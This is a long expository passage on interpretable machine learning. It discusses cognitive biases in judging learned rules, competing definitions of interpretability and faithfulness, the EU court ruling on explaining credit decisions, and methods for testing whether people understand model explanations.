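Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules with a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% of participants chose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

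Tversky and Kahneman explained it by representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical example. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to the description makes it fit her better. A longer rule might likewise seem more convincing if its extra conditions bring it closer to the reader's picture of a poisonous mushroom.

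Kliegr (2018), in *Cognitive biases and interpretability of inductively learnt rules*, repeated the problem online with a woman called Jenny. Of 150 people, 102 (68%) chose the longer description. When the longer description said that Jenny was *not* active in the feminist movement, 32 of 150 (21%) chose it. The longer description therefore persuaded most people only when the added detail fit Jenny.

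In another version, one option was that Jenny was a bank teller and that it was not known whether she was active in the feminist movement. This option was chosen by 75 people, and the plain statement that she was a cashier in a bank by 37, although the added clause contained no information about her. Kliegr's explanation is that people took the plain statement to mean a cashier who was not a feminist, because another option had mentioned feminism. If so, they were comparing different statements from the ones the experimenter intended, and their choice did not break a law of probability.

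Adding a condition can also make a rule more likely to be right, so preferring longer rules isn't necessarily a fallacy like the one in the Linda problem. In that problem, the detail about feminism is part of the claim people judge, and adding detail to a claim can't make it more probable. A rule's conditions only determine which cases its claim is about. Suppose that 60 of 100 mushrooms with white veils are poisonous, and that 50 of the 100 also have silky stalks, and 45 of those 50 are poisonous. Adding the condition about stalks raises the chance that the rule is right from 60% to 90%, though a different condition could have lowered it.

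Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, accept that a rule with more conditions can generally pick out a purer group. One participant quoted by Kliegr preferred the five-condition mushroom rule because it gave "a much tighter definition" than a rule with one condition. That is a sensible guess for someone who doesn't know how often either rule is right, but it was wrong here because the researchers had deliberately paired rules of similar quality.

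Some participants may instead have misread "and". In everyday English, "he invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues. Hertwig and colleagues (2008) found that about half of their participants considered "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" ambiguous. When asked to shade a diagram, about a quarter marked everyone who fitted either description. A person who reads a rule this way will think each new condition adds cases to it, when it removes them. Kliegr and colleagues expect such readers to overestimate how many cases support a long rule, and so to find it more plausible.

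Experiment 2 tested this explanation by adding quiz questions in which one rule had conditions that excluded each other. In an example from Kliegr's slides, the rule applied to films that were both religious horror and based on children's books, and the correct answer was to prefer the alternative. Among people who passed the new quiz, the correlation for cities disappeared (τ = −0.03), but for mushrooms it was still 0.28 (p < 0.001). Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that misreading "and" explains part of the preference for longer rules, and that something else must contribute to it for mushrooms.

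However, besides clarifying one word, the new questions may have changed the mix of participants. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who remained were probably more careful or better at logic in general, so their preferences might have differed even without the clarification. For mushrooms, the drop from 0.37 to 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance, although Kliegr's slides count it as an effect. The wording had also been fairly explicit from the start, since every rule said its conditions applied "simultaneously".

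### Confidence without support

In the first two experiments, participants did not know how well the rules fitted the data. Programs that learn rules usually report this as two figures, confidence and support. Confidence is the proportion of the cases meeting a rule's conditions that the rule predicts correctly. Support is the number of cases it predicts correctly, often given as a percentage of the whole data set.

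Fürnkranz and colleagues showed both figures in Experiment 3, which used the 32 pairs about films because those rules differed most in quality. For example, one rule predicted bad ratings for English-language films and was right for 518 out of 995, or 52%. The other also required a 2010 release and was right for 29 out of 55, or 53%. The second rule has slightly higher confidence, but the evidence for it is much weaker. If the films are treated as random samples, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first rule and 13 for the second, so the one-point difference is almost no evidence that the second rule is better.

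Forty participants made 160 judgments while seeing the rules' confidence and support. Their preferences correlated at 0.24 with confidence (p < 0.001) and −0.08 with support (p = 0.36). In Experiment 1, where participants saw neither, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.07. Fürnkranz and colleagues infer that seeing the confidence caused the change, which is reasonable if the two groups were otherwise similar.

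Ignoring support is an instance of insensitivity to sample size. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this bias by asking participants about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. They asked which hospital would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. The answer is the smaller one, because small samples vary more. If boys and girls are equally likely, it should have about 55 such days and the larger hospital about 25. Only 22% of participants got this right, and most thought the numbers would be about the same.

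This bias could lead people to favour long rules. A program can usually find a combination of conditions that fits a small group of cases very well, so long rules tend to have higher confidence and lower support. A reader who looks only at confidence will choose the long rule, even if it fits those cases partly by chance.

The result also weakens the explanation based on "and", according to which long rules appeal to people because they seem to cover more cases. When participants in Experiment 3 could see how many cases each rule covered, it made no difference to them. However, people may react differently to a displayed number than to their own impression, and Experiment 3 dealt only with films, for which length had not mattered in the first place.

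### Relevance and recognition

Perhaps people look for a condition that seems like a good reason and pay less attention to the rest. In Experiment 4, a separate group rated how relevant individual conditions were, for example whether an Academy Award nomination would contribute to a film's good or bad ratings. The researchers then checked whether people in Experiment 1 had preferred the rule with the more relevant conditions.

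| Subject | τ with the most relevant condition | τ with the average relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Films | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Mushrooms | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Traffic | 0.01 | 0.04 |

All the correlations except those for traffic were significant. Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that a single relevant condition can be enough to make a rule plausible. They suggest that traffic was an exception because most of its conditions were geographical regions, which are associated with accidents but don't seem to cause them.

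Relevance and length are hard to separate in this analysis because a longer rule has more chances to include a condition that people consider important. The mushroom results fit this pattern, since the preferred rules tended to have a more relevant best condition but lower average relevance. People might have preferred them because of the best condition, or because they liked longer rules for some other reason.

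The mushroom results also show no sign of the weak evidence effect, in which a weak argument for a conclusion makes people believe it less. Martire and colleagues (2013) observed this effect in an experiment on forensic evidence, where evidence that weakly supported a suspect's guilt made participants less convinced of it. If the effect applied to rules, a weak condition would make a long rule less convincing, yet people preferred mushroom rules with lower average relevance. However, Fürnkranz and colleagues intended Experiment 4 only as preparation for a proper test, and some of its ratings came from very few people.

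Experiment 5 concerned the recognition heuristic, the habit of assuming that a familiar thing ranks higher than an unfamiliar one. For example, many people in the West guess that Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing because they have heard of Hong Kong, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. A long rule is more likely to contain something the reader recognises. It is also more likely to contain something unfamiliar, but Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that people under time pressure give more weight to what they recognise. This does not fit their experiments very well, because they removed anyone who spent less than three minutes on a page.

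The researchers estimated how familiar each condition was from the PageRank of its Wikipedia article, a score based on the links that lead to it. The correlation between plausibility and the highest PageRank in a rule was 0.07 for cities, −0.07 for films and 0.05 for traffic, none of them significant. They point out that two of the three are in the expected direction, but this is no better than chance. Recognition may still matter, because PageRank measures how central an article is to Wikipedia, not whether a participant had heard of its subject.

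The five experiments collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on the four subject areas, that no participants took part as experts and that no psychologist helped design the study. They asked others to repeat it in different subject areas. Four years later, in the talk *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz (2024) still cited only the 2020 study for its result on length and plausibility. Earlier work had found similar preferences. Kononenko's doctors had rejected rules as too short, and Allahyari and Lavesson's students had rated larger models as more understandable in one of two subject areas.

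### Rules that go in the wrong direction

People may also reject a rule because it contradicts what they know. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) studied rules for detecting early dementia from patients' age, sex, education and answers to two short memory and reasoning tests. Their program learned accurate rules, but some of the conditions made no sense to a neurologist. One rule classified a patient as normal if she had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

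The researchers specified the direction in which each factor could affect the program's diagnosis. Wrong answers and greater age could only count as evidence of impairment, and more education could only count as evidence against it. If the program was about to add a condition that went the other way, it had to choose a different one. These restrictions are called monotonicity constraints, and they make the resulting rules more justifiable.

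Pazzani and colleagues compared the two versions of the program on 50 random divisions of the data, each with 210 patients for training and 105 for testing. Without the constraints, a list of rules contained 4.65 conditions on average, 2.13 of them in the wrong direction. With the constraints, it contained 4.30, all in the right direction. Accuracy was 90.6% without them and 90.7% with them.

Two things let the program avoid the strange conditions without losing accuracy. As a rule grows, fewer patients meet its conditions, so a coincidence among those few can look like a useful pattern. Often, several conditions also fit the data equally well, and the program picks one regardless of whether it makes sense. When the researchers reversed all the constraints, accuracy fell significantly, to 88.1%, so the expected directions reflected more than preference.

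Pazzani and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that people preferred rules that did not violate the constraints. A later study by Pazzani and others (2001), cited by Fürnkranz and colleagues, found that experts considered such rules more acceptable. The experts' preference is better founded than a preference for longer rules, because it rests on knowledge about the disease that the program did not have.

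### Should programs learn the rules people prefer?

In 2024, Fürnkranz summarised the first experiment as providing "no evidence that shorter rules are better understood". That is correct, but only because the experiment did not test understanding. Participants never had to apply a rule to a mushroom, so the results concern plausibility, not comprehensibility. Someone might find the five-condition rule more convincing and still make more mistakes when applying it, just as Huysmans and colleagues' students made more mistakes with larger models.

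It also makes sense to design for a preference only if the preference has a good cause. If people like long rules because they misread "and", a program that produces longer rules will please them by encouraging the mistake. Clearer wording would be a better remedy, even if it made the rules seem less convincing. Kliegr and colleagues accept that a person who finds a rule plausible may have misunderstood it, and propose that designers try to make a rule's perceived plausibility match how well the data support it.

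Kliegr and colleagues review twenty biases and suggest a countermeasure for nearly all of them, usually a change in presentation. To make readers notice sample size, a program could show that a rule was right for 80 of 100 films instead of reporting a confidence of 80%, or it could include a margin of error. Repetition makes statements more believable, so a program should remove rules that largely duplicate one another. Readers who tend to pick out rules that confirm their views could be told to look for evidence on both sides. In one experiment, such instructions reduced the share of participants who showed a related bias from 50% to 27.5%. Most of these suggestions come from experiments unrelated to machine learning, and Kliegr and colleagues say researchers still need to test them on rules.

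When the data support two rules equally well, as with the pair about mushrooms, matching plausibility to the data does not help a designer choose between them. She could instead pick the one that people find easier to accept. Gabriel and colleagues (2014) showed that a program can favour conditions with related meanings while losing little accuracy. For example, people tend to trust a rule about cities more if it combines being a European capital of culture with having many book publishers than if it combines the first condition with one about airlines. But Kliegr points out that varied evidence can be more persuasive. People more readily believe that all mammals need vitamin K after learning that hippopotamuses and hamsters need it than after learning that hippopotamuses and rhinoceroses do.

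Choosing the more acceptable rule can also mislead people about the model. Suppose the bank tells a refused applicant that it turns down anyone who has less than $6,000 in the account, earns less than $70,000 and rents their home. This is true of the formula in the loan example, because it refuses everyone up to the age of 80 who meets the first two conditions, whether they rent or not. Mentioning renting may make the explanation more convincing to an applicant who rents. But she may also conclude that buying a home would help, when the model does not use that information.

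Sometimes the data deserve no more trust than the reader. Pazzani and colleagues' program found support in its training data for treating ignorance of the date as a sign of health. To agree with that evidence, a neurologist would have had to accept what was probably a coincidence. Testing the rules on new patients would not have shown which to prefer, because the sensible and strange rules were equally accurate. The expert's knowledge was the best reason for choosing between them.

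## Should interpretability be defined by the person who receives the explanation?

The neurologist who read Pazzani and colleagues' rules objected to them because of knowledge other readers may lack. Fürnkranz and colleagues' definitions allow for such differences, since they all refer to a person or a user, but they don't specify which one. Some researchers go further and hold that a model is interpretable only to a particular reader with a particular purpose. Others reply that designers can't build to a standard that changes with the audience, and that such a standard encourages them to please readers instead of informing them.

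### The case for the reader

The argument for defining interpretability by the reader has three premises.

1. An explanation answers a question that someone has asked.
2. Whether an answer informs people depends on what they asked, what they already know and what they want to do.
3. A model is interpretable only to the extent that people can learn what they need to know from it, or from explanations of it.

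If all three are true, interpretability is a relation between a model, a reader and a task. This relation can still be a matter of fact, just as a shelf is within reach of some people and not others regardless of anyone's opinion.

The first premise comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) describes a guest who asks why a tower must cast such a long shadow. The host answers that he built it in 1930 and made it 175 feet high, one foot for each year since Marie Antoinette's birth. A physics teacher would have mentioned the angle of the sun. According to AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation*, van Fraassen gives a why-question three parts: a topic (the fact to be explained), a contrast class (the alternatives to that fact), and a relevance relation (which determines what sort of answer counts).

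The right explanation of a decision can depend on what the person is comparing it with, even when the model and the decision stay the same. Suppose the applicant from the loan example has a neighbour of the same age, with the same $4,000 in the bank but an income of $100,000. The neighbour scores 0.60 − 0.24 + 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.55 and gets a loan. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her when it would accept the average applicant, the answer is mainly her balance, but if she asks why it refused her and accepted her neighbour, the answer is entirely her income.

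*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and found that, in everyday explanation, people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and speakers choose what to mention based on what they think the listener believes. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) adds that a contrast makes the explainer's job easier, because she needs to know only how the two cases differ. Most of this research is about people explaining events to each other, so applying it to models is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

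For the second premise, Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, contrasts the users of models with students of science. We expect a physics student to learn enough to follow the best explanations in physics, but we don't expect a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist, so an explanation that only a computer scientist can follow will never be useful to them. He complains that researchers often build explanations for themselves.

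Páez nevertheless rejects van Fraassen's theory because he thinks it lacks any objectivity. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon had similarly complained in 1987 that without limits on what counts as relevant, almost anything could explain almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* separates two claims. The first, which nearly everyone accepts, is that audiences differ in what they want explained. The second, which it attributes to van Fraassen, is that even after we have fully specified the fact to be explained, whether something explains it still depends on someone's interests. The argument about models depends only on the first, weaker claim and the observation that readers differ in what they know. Someone can therefore accept the argument and still insist that an explanation be true.

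Only the third premise is in dispute. A critic can agree that readers differ but prefer to call a model's effect on them "usability" and reserve "interpretable" for a property of the model. The case for the wider definition therefore depends largely on whether researchers can measure the relation between model and reader well enough for the definition to be useful.

### Defining interpretability by its effects

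Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, treat interpretability as a latent property, which researchers can't observe directly and must infer. Designers can change the number of features, the layout, or how much of the model's workings people see, and researchers can then measure whether people predict the model's output, follow its advice when they should, or find its faults. They think user behaviour, not the designer's intuition, should determine what counts as interpretable. They also expect this to vary with the user, since a regulator investigating a refused loan and a data scientist repairing the model may need different things.

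Their experiments test this view well because everyone saw the same predictions and only the presentation of the model changed. People could more easily predict the output of a clear model with two features, but seeing a model's workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes. If the same change improves one outcome and harms the other, a single hidden property may not explain both. It would then be safer to report what people could do with a model than to give it one score for interpretability.

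Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, do propose a single score. They call the recipient of the information the target model, which may be a person or a simple program, and compare its errors on some task before and after it receives the information. A procedure for conveying information is δ-interpretable (delta-interpretable) if

error afterwards ≤ δ × error beforehand.

Suppose a loan officer misjudges 20 applicants in 100, studies an explanation of the bank's model, and then misjudges 12. The smallest δ that fits is 12/20 = 0.6. A δ of 0 would mean that she no longer made errors, and a δ above 1 would mean that she made more than before. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the procedure to a teacher and the target model to a student. The student's parent judges the teacher by testing the student before and after the lesson.

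The score applies to the procedure that passes on the information. An earlier version, *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), applied it to the complex model itself, which counted as δ-interpretable if some procedure could achieve the improvement. The change makes sense because one procedure may convey information from the same model better than another.

The definition also requires the recipient to remain the same kind of model. In one example, a complex model predicts medical costs from 264 groups of diagnoses, while the recipient is a linear model that uses only 32. A procedure may change the linear model's weights or the features it uses. But the information that two illnesses together cost more than the sum of their separate costs would be useless to the linear model, because it cannot represent this. A person who lacks the background to understand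 an explanation is in much the same position.

Dhurandhar and colleagues let the researcher choose the measure of performance, so their definition is flexible but means something different in each use. In a semiconductor factory, the measure was the yield of an engineer's manufacturing process after he studied a list of rules. For book reviews, it was the number of words the informed model picked out that people would expect to matter. The first measures practical benefit, while the second is closer to justifiability, since it rewards agreement with what people already believe.

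The definition has a more serious problem when the model is bad. Suppose the loan officer learns to predict the bank's model perfectly and starts to decide as it does, but the model is less accurate than she was. Her errors increase and δ rises above 1, although she has understood the model. Dhurandhar and colleagues call the teacher in such a case "interpretable but bad", and so concede that δ depends on how good the model is as well as on how well the person understood it. A researcher can avoid this problem by making the person's task to predict the model's output. The definition is then close to Fürnkranz and colleagues' comprehensibility, with the advantage that it accounts for what the person could do beforehand.

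### Faithful or merely convincing

A reader can be satisfied with a false explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore argue that human judgement should play no part in deciding whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its prediction. People who knew the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

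They don't accept better decisions as evidence either. In their invented example, a program claims to highlight the words that led to its prediction, but it actually highlights random meaningful words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the program sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and gets 80 of 100 right. A user who reverses the answer whenever she sees highlighted punctuation will get all 100 right without learning anything true about how the program classifies reviews. A real program would hardly behave like this, but users will benefit a little whenever explanations happen to look better for correct predictions.

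The example also counts against Dhurandhar and colleagues' definition. The user's errors fall from 20 to 0, so δ is 0, the best possible score. The experimenter could avoid this score by taking the program away before the second test, as the parent in the analogy presumably would. The random highlights would have taught the user nothing she could use alone.

But the objection only shows that readers' satisfaction, or even their success, is not enough. It leaves open whether an explanation must be both faithful and comprehensible to its readers, as Páez requires. He wants a simplified model of a complex one to be as faithful as possible, with its limits clearly stated, and to make sense to the people who will use it. He compares it to a subway map, which distorts distances to make the network easy to follow but must still show the right lines, stations and intersections.

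The two requirements call for different tests. Researchers can check whether highlighted words mattered by deleting them and seeing whether the prediction changes, which takes no participants, but they need readers to check whether the highlights are understood. One test mixes the two by showing participants an input and its explanation, but not the model, and asking them to predict the output. Jacovi and Goldberg mention this among the ways of assessing faithfulness, and it is compatible with their rule because participants don't judge the explanation's quality. When participants predict incorrectly, though, the researcher can't tell from their answers alone whether the explanation was wrong or they misread it.

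An explanation can match a model's predictions without being faithful to how the model makes them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates this with predictions of rearrest. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model that uses race may give nearly the same predictions. Anyone who took the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly conclude that the first used race.

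Rudin goes further, saying that explanations of this kind "must be wrong", since a completely faithful one would be identical to the model and make the original unnecessary. This argument is persuasive for a second model meant to replace the first everywhere, but it doesn't apply to every true statement about a model. "With $14,000 in the account, you would have received the loan" is completely accurate for the bank's formula without copying it. Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, but they conclude that researchers should measure degrees of it and find out where an explanation is faithful enough to use.

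### Choosing the form in advance

Rudin would rather avoid separate explanations and build models that people can read directly. For her, an interpretable model is usually one whose form the designer has constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what is known about the domain. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, express this as a search for the model with the lowest value of

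average error + C × interpretability penalty,

among the models that satisfy any absolute constraints. C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a lower penalty. Suppose the penalty is a tree's number of leaves, and the choice is between a tree with 4 leaves that is wrong 10% of the time and one with 12 leaves that is wrong 9% of the time. If C is 0.002, the small tree scores 0.10 + 0.008 = 0.108 and the large one 0.09 + 0.024 = 0.114, so the program chooses the small tree. If C is 0.001, the scores are 0.104 and 0.102, and it chooses the large one.

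The interpretability penalty can depend on properties other than a model's size. A designer might require that a higher income never lower a score, that each feature contribute separately, or that the model obey the laws of physics. Rudin and colleagues point out that a model that used only a few pixels of a photograph would hardly be interpretable, so for photographs they prefer models that compare an image with past cases. They don't expect a single definition of interpretability to be best for every domain.

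Unlike the reader-based definition, this approach gives the designer a criterion that a program can calculate. The program may compare millions of decision trees before choosing one, and nobody can test each one on readers. A model that meets the criterion will also still meet it when the bank hires new staff.

Some benefits of a simple model, such as fewer data-entry errors, don't depend on comprehension. Rudin writes that COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 2% of forms with two entries. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

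However, Rudin and colleagues say the constraints are meant to make models easier for humans to understand. Each constraint therefore rests on a prediction that it will help readers, and that prediction may be wrong. For example, Lage and colleagues expected named groups of conditions to help people, but the names slowed them down. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Researchers had treated attention, the weights that some language models give to the words they read, as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on its faithfulness.

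Rudin and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a definition may need several rounds of revision with domain experts, and that a model that satisfies it may still not be interpretable enough to use. They therefore differ from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mostly on when to consult people. Both positions allow a designer to constrain the model's form first and then test the result on readers. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) derives the constraints from general premises about interpretability instead of setting them for each domain. This may make the choice of constraints less arbitrary, but the derivation cannot establish that its premises are true of the people who will read the model.

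### Explanations that are hard to compute

Theoretical computer scientists can leave readers out altogether by comparing kinds of model according to how much computation their explanations require. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) is a recent example of work on this difficulty. (A semifactual says what could have changed without affecting the outcome, as in "even if you had earned $80,000, the bank would have refused you.")

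With the bank's formula, finding a counterfactual takes one division. The applicant is 0.20 short and each extra $1,000 in the account adds 0.02, so she needs $10,000 more. With a decision tree, a program can search the leaves that lead to acceptance for the one that requires the smallest change. A neural network may combine its features in so many ways that neither shortcut works. Just 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion possible applicants, and no known method is quick for every network.

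An advantage of such comparisons is that a proof needs no participants and covers every model of a given type. The results also matter in practice, because a bank can only send explanations it can compute.

But computers and readers have difficulty with different things. A computer can find counterfactuals for a linear formula with 10,000 features almost instantly, though no one could follow the formula. Conversely, a program may search for hours to find the shortest explanation of a decision, which a person then reads in a few seconds. These comparisons can establish whether an explanation is available, but not whether anyone will understand it.

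### How often researchers test explanations on people

The remaining objections are practical. Tests with people cost money, are hard to repeat because each group of participants is different, and may reward explanations that are merely persuasive. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, answer that researchers already use datasets with similar faults to test models' accuracy. These datasets took a long time to assemble, contain their makers' biases and may not resemble the cases for which someone will use the model.

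Whether persuasion is a problem depends on the task participants are given. A persuasive explanation will get good ratings whether or not it is true, but confidence won't help participants who have to predict the model's output and get it wrong. Suh and colleagues found that many studies used weaker tests. Some asked little more than whether people thought the result was explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously worse alternative.

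They also tried to find out how often researchers test explanations on people. With a librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers. They first searched for words such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning", or for the abbreviation XAI (explainable AI), and found 18,254 papers, excluding reviews. They then kept only papers in which a word such as "human" or "user" came just before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", which left 253. Three people read each of these, set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the other 237 included a test of their method on people. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers from the first search.

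This figure is best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues checked only the 253 papers, so the calculation assumes that none of the other 18,001 included a test with people. The second search had no term for "user study", "participants" or "survey", and it would have missed any experiment that the abstract didn't mention. It would also have missed the 2018 paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose abstract reports experiments with 3,800 participants but contains none of the required phrases. The total of 18,254 is also too large for this calculation, because it includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery and make no claim about ordinary users.

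Suh and colleagues reply that even if their estimate of 0.7% were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. But it could be higher, because they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated their method with users. Papers at leading conferences may not be typical, though. Both results indicate that most researchers who propose an explanation method don't test it on people, but they differ on how large that majority is.

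Some of the 109 relevant papers without such a test justified leaving it out by saying that their method was explainable by design. Rudin's approach doesn't support that excuse, since she and her colleagues expect a definition to need revision. Other papers had compared their method's output with labels that people had supplied earlier. That comparison shows at most that a program agrees with people, possibly for reasons they wouldn't understand.

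### What EU law requires

A court had to decide what counts as an intelligible explanation after an Austrian phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, had used an automated assessment to rate her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

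The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Legal scholars had disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, which isn't binding. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that the company should disclose its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert thought it should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's own, so that she could check this information.

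*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, confirmed that there is a right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company can't refuse to give an explanation because the calculation is complex. If it believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit them to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

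The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that an algorithm is not an intelligible explanation. The judgment is narrower because it refers to a complex formula. A bank that used the three-term formula from the loan example might argue that its customers could understand the formula, and the judgment doesn't settle whether that would be enough.

The judges derived these requirements from what the recipient needs to do. The information is mainly meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. In this respect the judgment supports defining interpretability by the recipient. It also requires explanations to be faithful, so a clear account of principles the company hadn't applied would fail. But the Court didn't require anyone to test whether recipients understand. Authorities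 and judges will decide what is intelligible, and their intuitions may be no better than a designer's.

For credit profiles like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but a single counterfactual would probably not be enough, because the person must also be able to understand which of her data the company used. If a bank told an applicant only that she needed $14,000 in her account, she would know how to get the loan next time but not that the bank had also counted her age, which she might have wanted to contest.

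## How can comprehension be measured?

Under the Court's judgment, authorities and judges decide whether an explanation is intelligible. A researcher can instead give people the explanation and a task they should be able to do only if they understand it. Such tasks are hard to design because people often give right answers without understanding the explanation.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly relied on knowing interpretability when they saw it. They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in how closely they resemble real use.

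In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their actual work. Doctors might diagnose patients with a model's help, or students might get homework hints from a program and then take a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim would also compare the program's explanations with ones written by people, since a program's hints could raise scores and still be worse than a teacher's. These experiments are expensive and need busy experts to take part.

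A human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay users can do it, as Lage and colleagues did with their questions about aliens. Researchers can then recruit many more participants and control what those participants know beforehand.

A functionally-grounded evaluation uses no participants. A program calculates some property of the model, such as the depth of a tree, and the researcher treats it as a stand-in for comprehension. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters. It may also be appropriate when a method is still immature or an experiment would be unethical. Piltaver and colleagues' survey shows the danger of skipping the experiments, because the number of leaves in a tree predicted people's ratings of whole trees almost perfectly but their response times much less reliably.

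Results at one level may not carry over to the next. To find out when they do, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. Researchers could search it for the factors that make tasks alike. Filling each cell would take an experiment in a real application, which Doshi-Velez and Kim admit would be expensive.

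However, the most realistic evaluation is not always the best measure of comprehension. Like the user in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, loan officers could make better decisions without understanding the model, perhaps only because the explanations made them spend longer on each case. A simplified task can separate comprehension from other causes of better decisions.

### Four tests of comprehension

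Imagine that a participant has the bank's formula in front of her. An applicant is 40 years old, earns $60,000 and has $10,000 in his account, which gives him a score of 0.48. Researchers could ask her any of these questions:

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | What does the model decide? | It refuses him. |
| Verification | Does the formula agree with a decision to accept him? | No. |
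| Counterfactual | Would the decision change if he had $12,000? | Yes, he would score 0.52. |
| Naming | In a few words, whom does the model turn down? | Mostly people with little in the account. |

Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its outputs. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, defined the term in much this way. When the output is a number, the usual measure is

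simulation error = |m − g|,

where m is the model's prediction and g is the person's guess of that prediction. If a model values an apartment at $1.1 million and a participant expected it to say $950,000, her simulation error is $150,000. The apartment's actual price doesn't matter.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how well people could predict a model's output separately from how closely they followed it. The clear model with two features was the easiest to predict. But in the second experiment on apartment prices, people who saw that model made estimates of typical prices that were no closer to its predictions than the estimates of people who saw a model with eight features and hidden workings were to theirs (p = 0.626). Using how closely people followed the model as a measure of understanding would have missed the difference in how well they could predict it.

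People can also do well on a simulation task without understanding the model. If a model is right 83% of the time, a participant who knows the true answers can predict its output 83% of the time without knowing anything about how it works. A participant may also rely on the wrong feature and still score well. If the applicants with small balances in an experiment also have low incomes, a participant who thinks the bank looks only at income will get most of the answers right.

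A counterfactual task can expose this mistake by changing the balance and keeping the income the same, but researchers use the name for several tasks. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, people say what would have to change for the model to give a particular output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead showed people an edited input and asked them to predict the output, because open-ended answers take more work to collect. Their task is closer to simulation, and a person could pass it without knowing what a refused applicant should do.

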